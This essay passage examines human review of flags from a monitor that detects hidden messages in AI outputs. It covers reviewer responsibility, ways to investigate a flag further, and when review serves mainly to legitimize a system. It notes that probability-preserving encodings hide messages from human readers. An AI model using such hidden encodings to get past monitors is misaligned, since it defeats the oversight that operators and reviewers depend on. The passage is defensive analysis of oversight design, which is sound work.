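Naming a reviewer can make it clearer who is responsible for how a flag is handled. This is fair if the reviewer has enough authority to act on the flag. Someone who can delay a penalty, ask for more information or report that the monitor is unreliable can reasonably be held responsible for not doing so. Blaming the same person for missing a hidden message that no reader could see would create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failure that they could not control.

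A reviewer can also investigate a flag further instead of trying to settle it by reading. They might have software test the text with a key, put the same request to the model again, or examine other outputs from the account. Software could run many of these checks automatically, but someone still has to decide how far a weak suspicion justifies searching a customer's conversations. They can make that decision without being able to see a hidden message.

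### When review would only legitimize

Human review would do nothing but legitimize a system if reviewers had no way to tell real cases from false alarms, their work had no other useful effect, and people trusted the system more because humans reviewed it. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Reviewers can't detect a hidden message by reading the text if the encoding method preserves the model's probabilities, but they can detect some cruder methods. None of the detection experiments measured how well reviewers do when they can also see the request, the account's history and the results of further tests.

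Review may have other benefits, depending on what a company lets its reviewers do. It may have none if they can only click "confirm" or "clear" and nobody can appeal. Appeals can change outcomes. Anthropic has reversed account bans on appeal, although a person may not have decided those appeals.

The experiments by Waldman and Martin and by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach are fairly good evidence that human involvement can make the public more willing to accept a system. They didn't test the engineers, managers and regulators who decide which other safeguards to use and whose misplaced trust could do more damage than the public's.

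Misplaced trust does the most harm if it leads a company to drop a better safeguard or release a model it would otherwise have held back. If the company changes nothing else, an ineffective review mainly wastes the reviewers' time and wrongly clears some flags. Green infers this kind of harm from policies and court cases, not from a comparison of organizations with and without human review. Researchers could test for it directly by asking managers to choose safeguards for a model and telling a random half of them that people will review its flagged outputs. If that half chose fewer safeguards, it would be evidence that companies use less of other protections when they expect human review.
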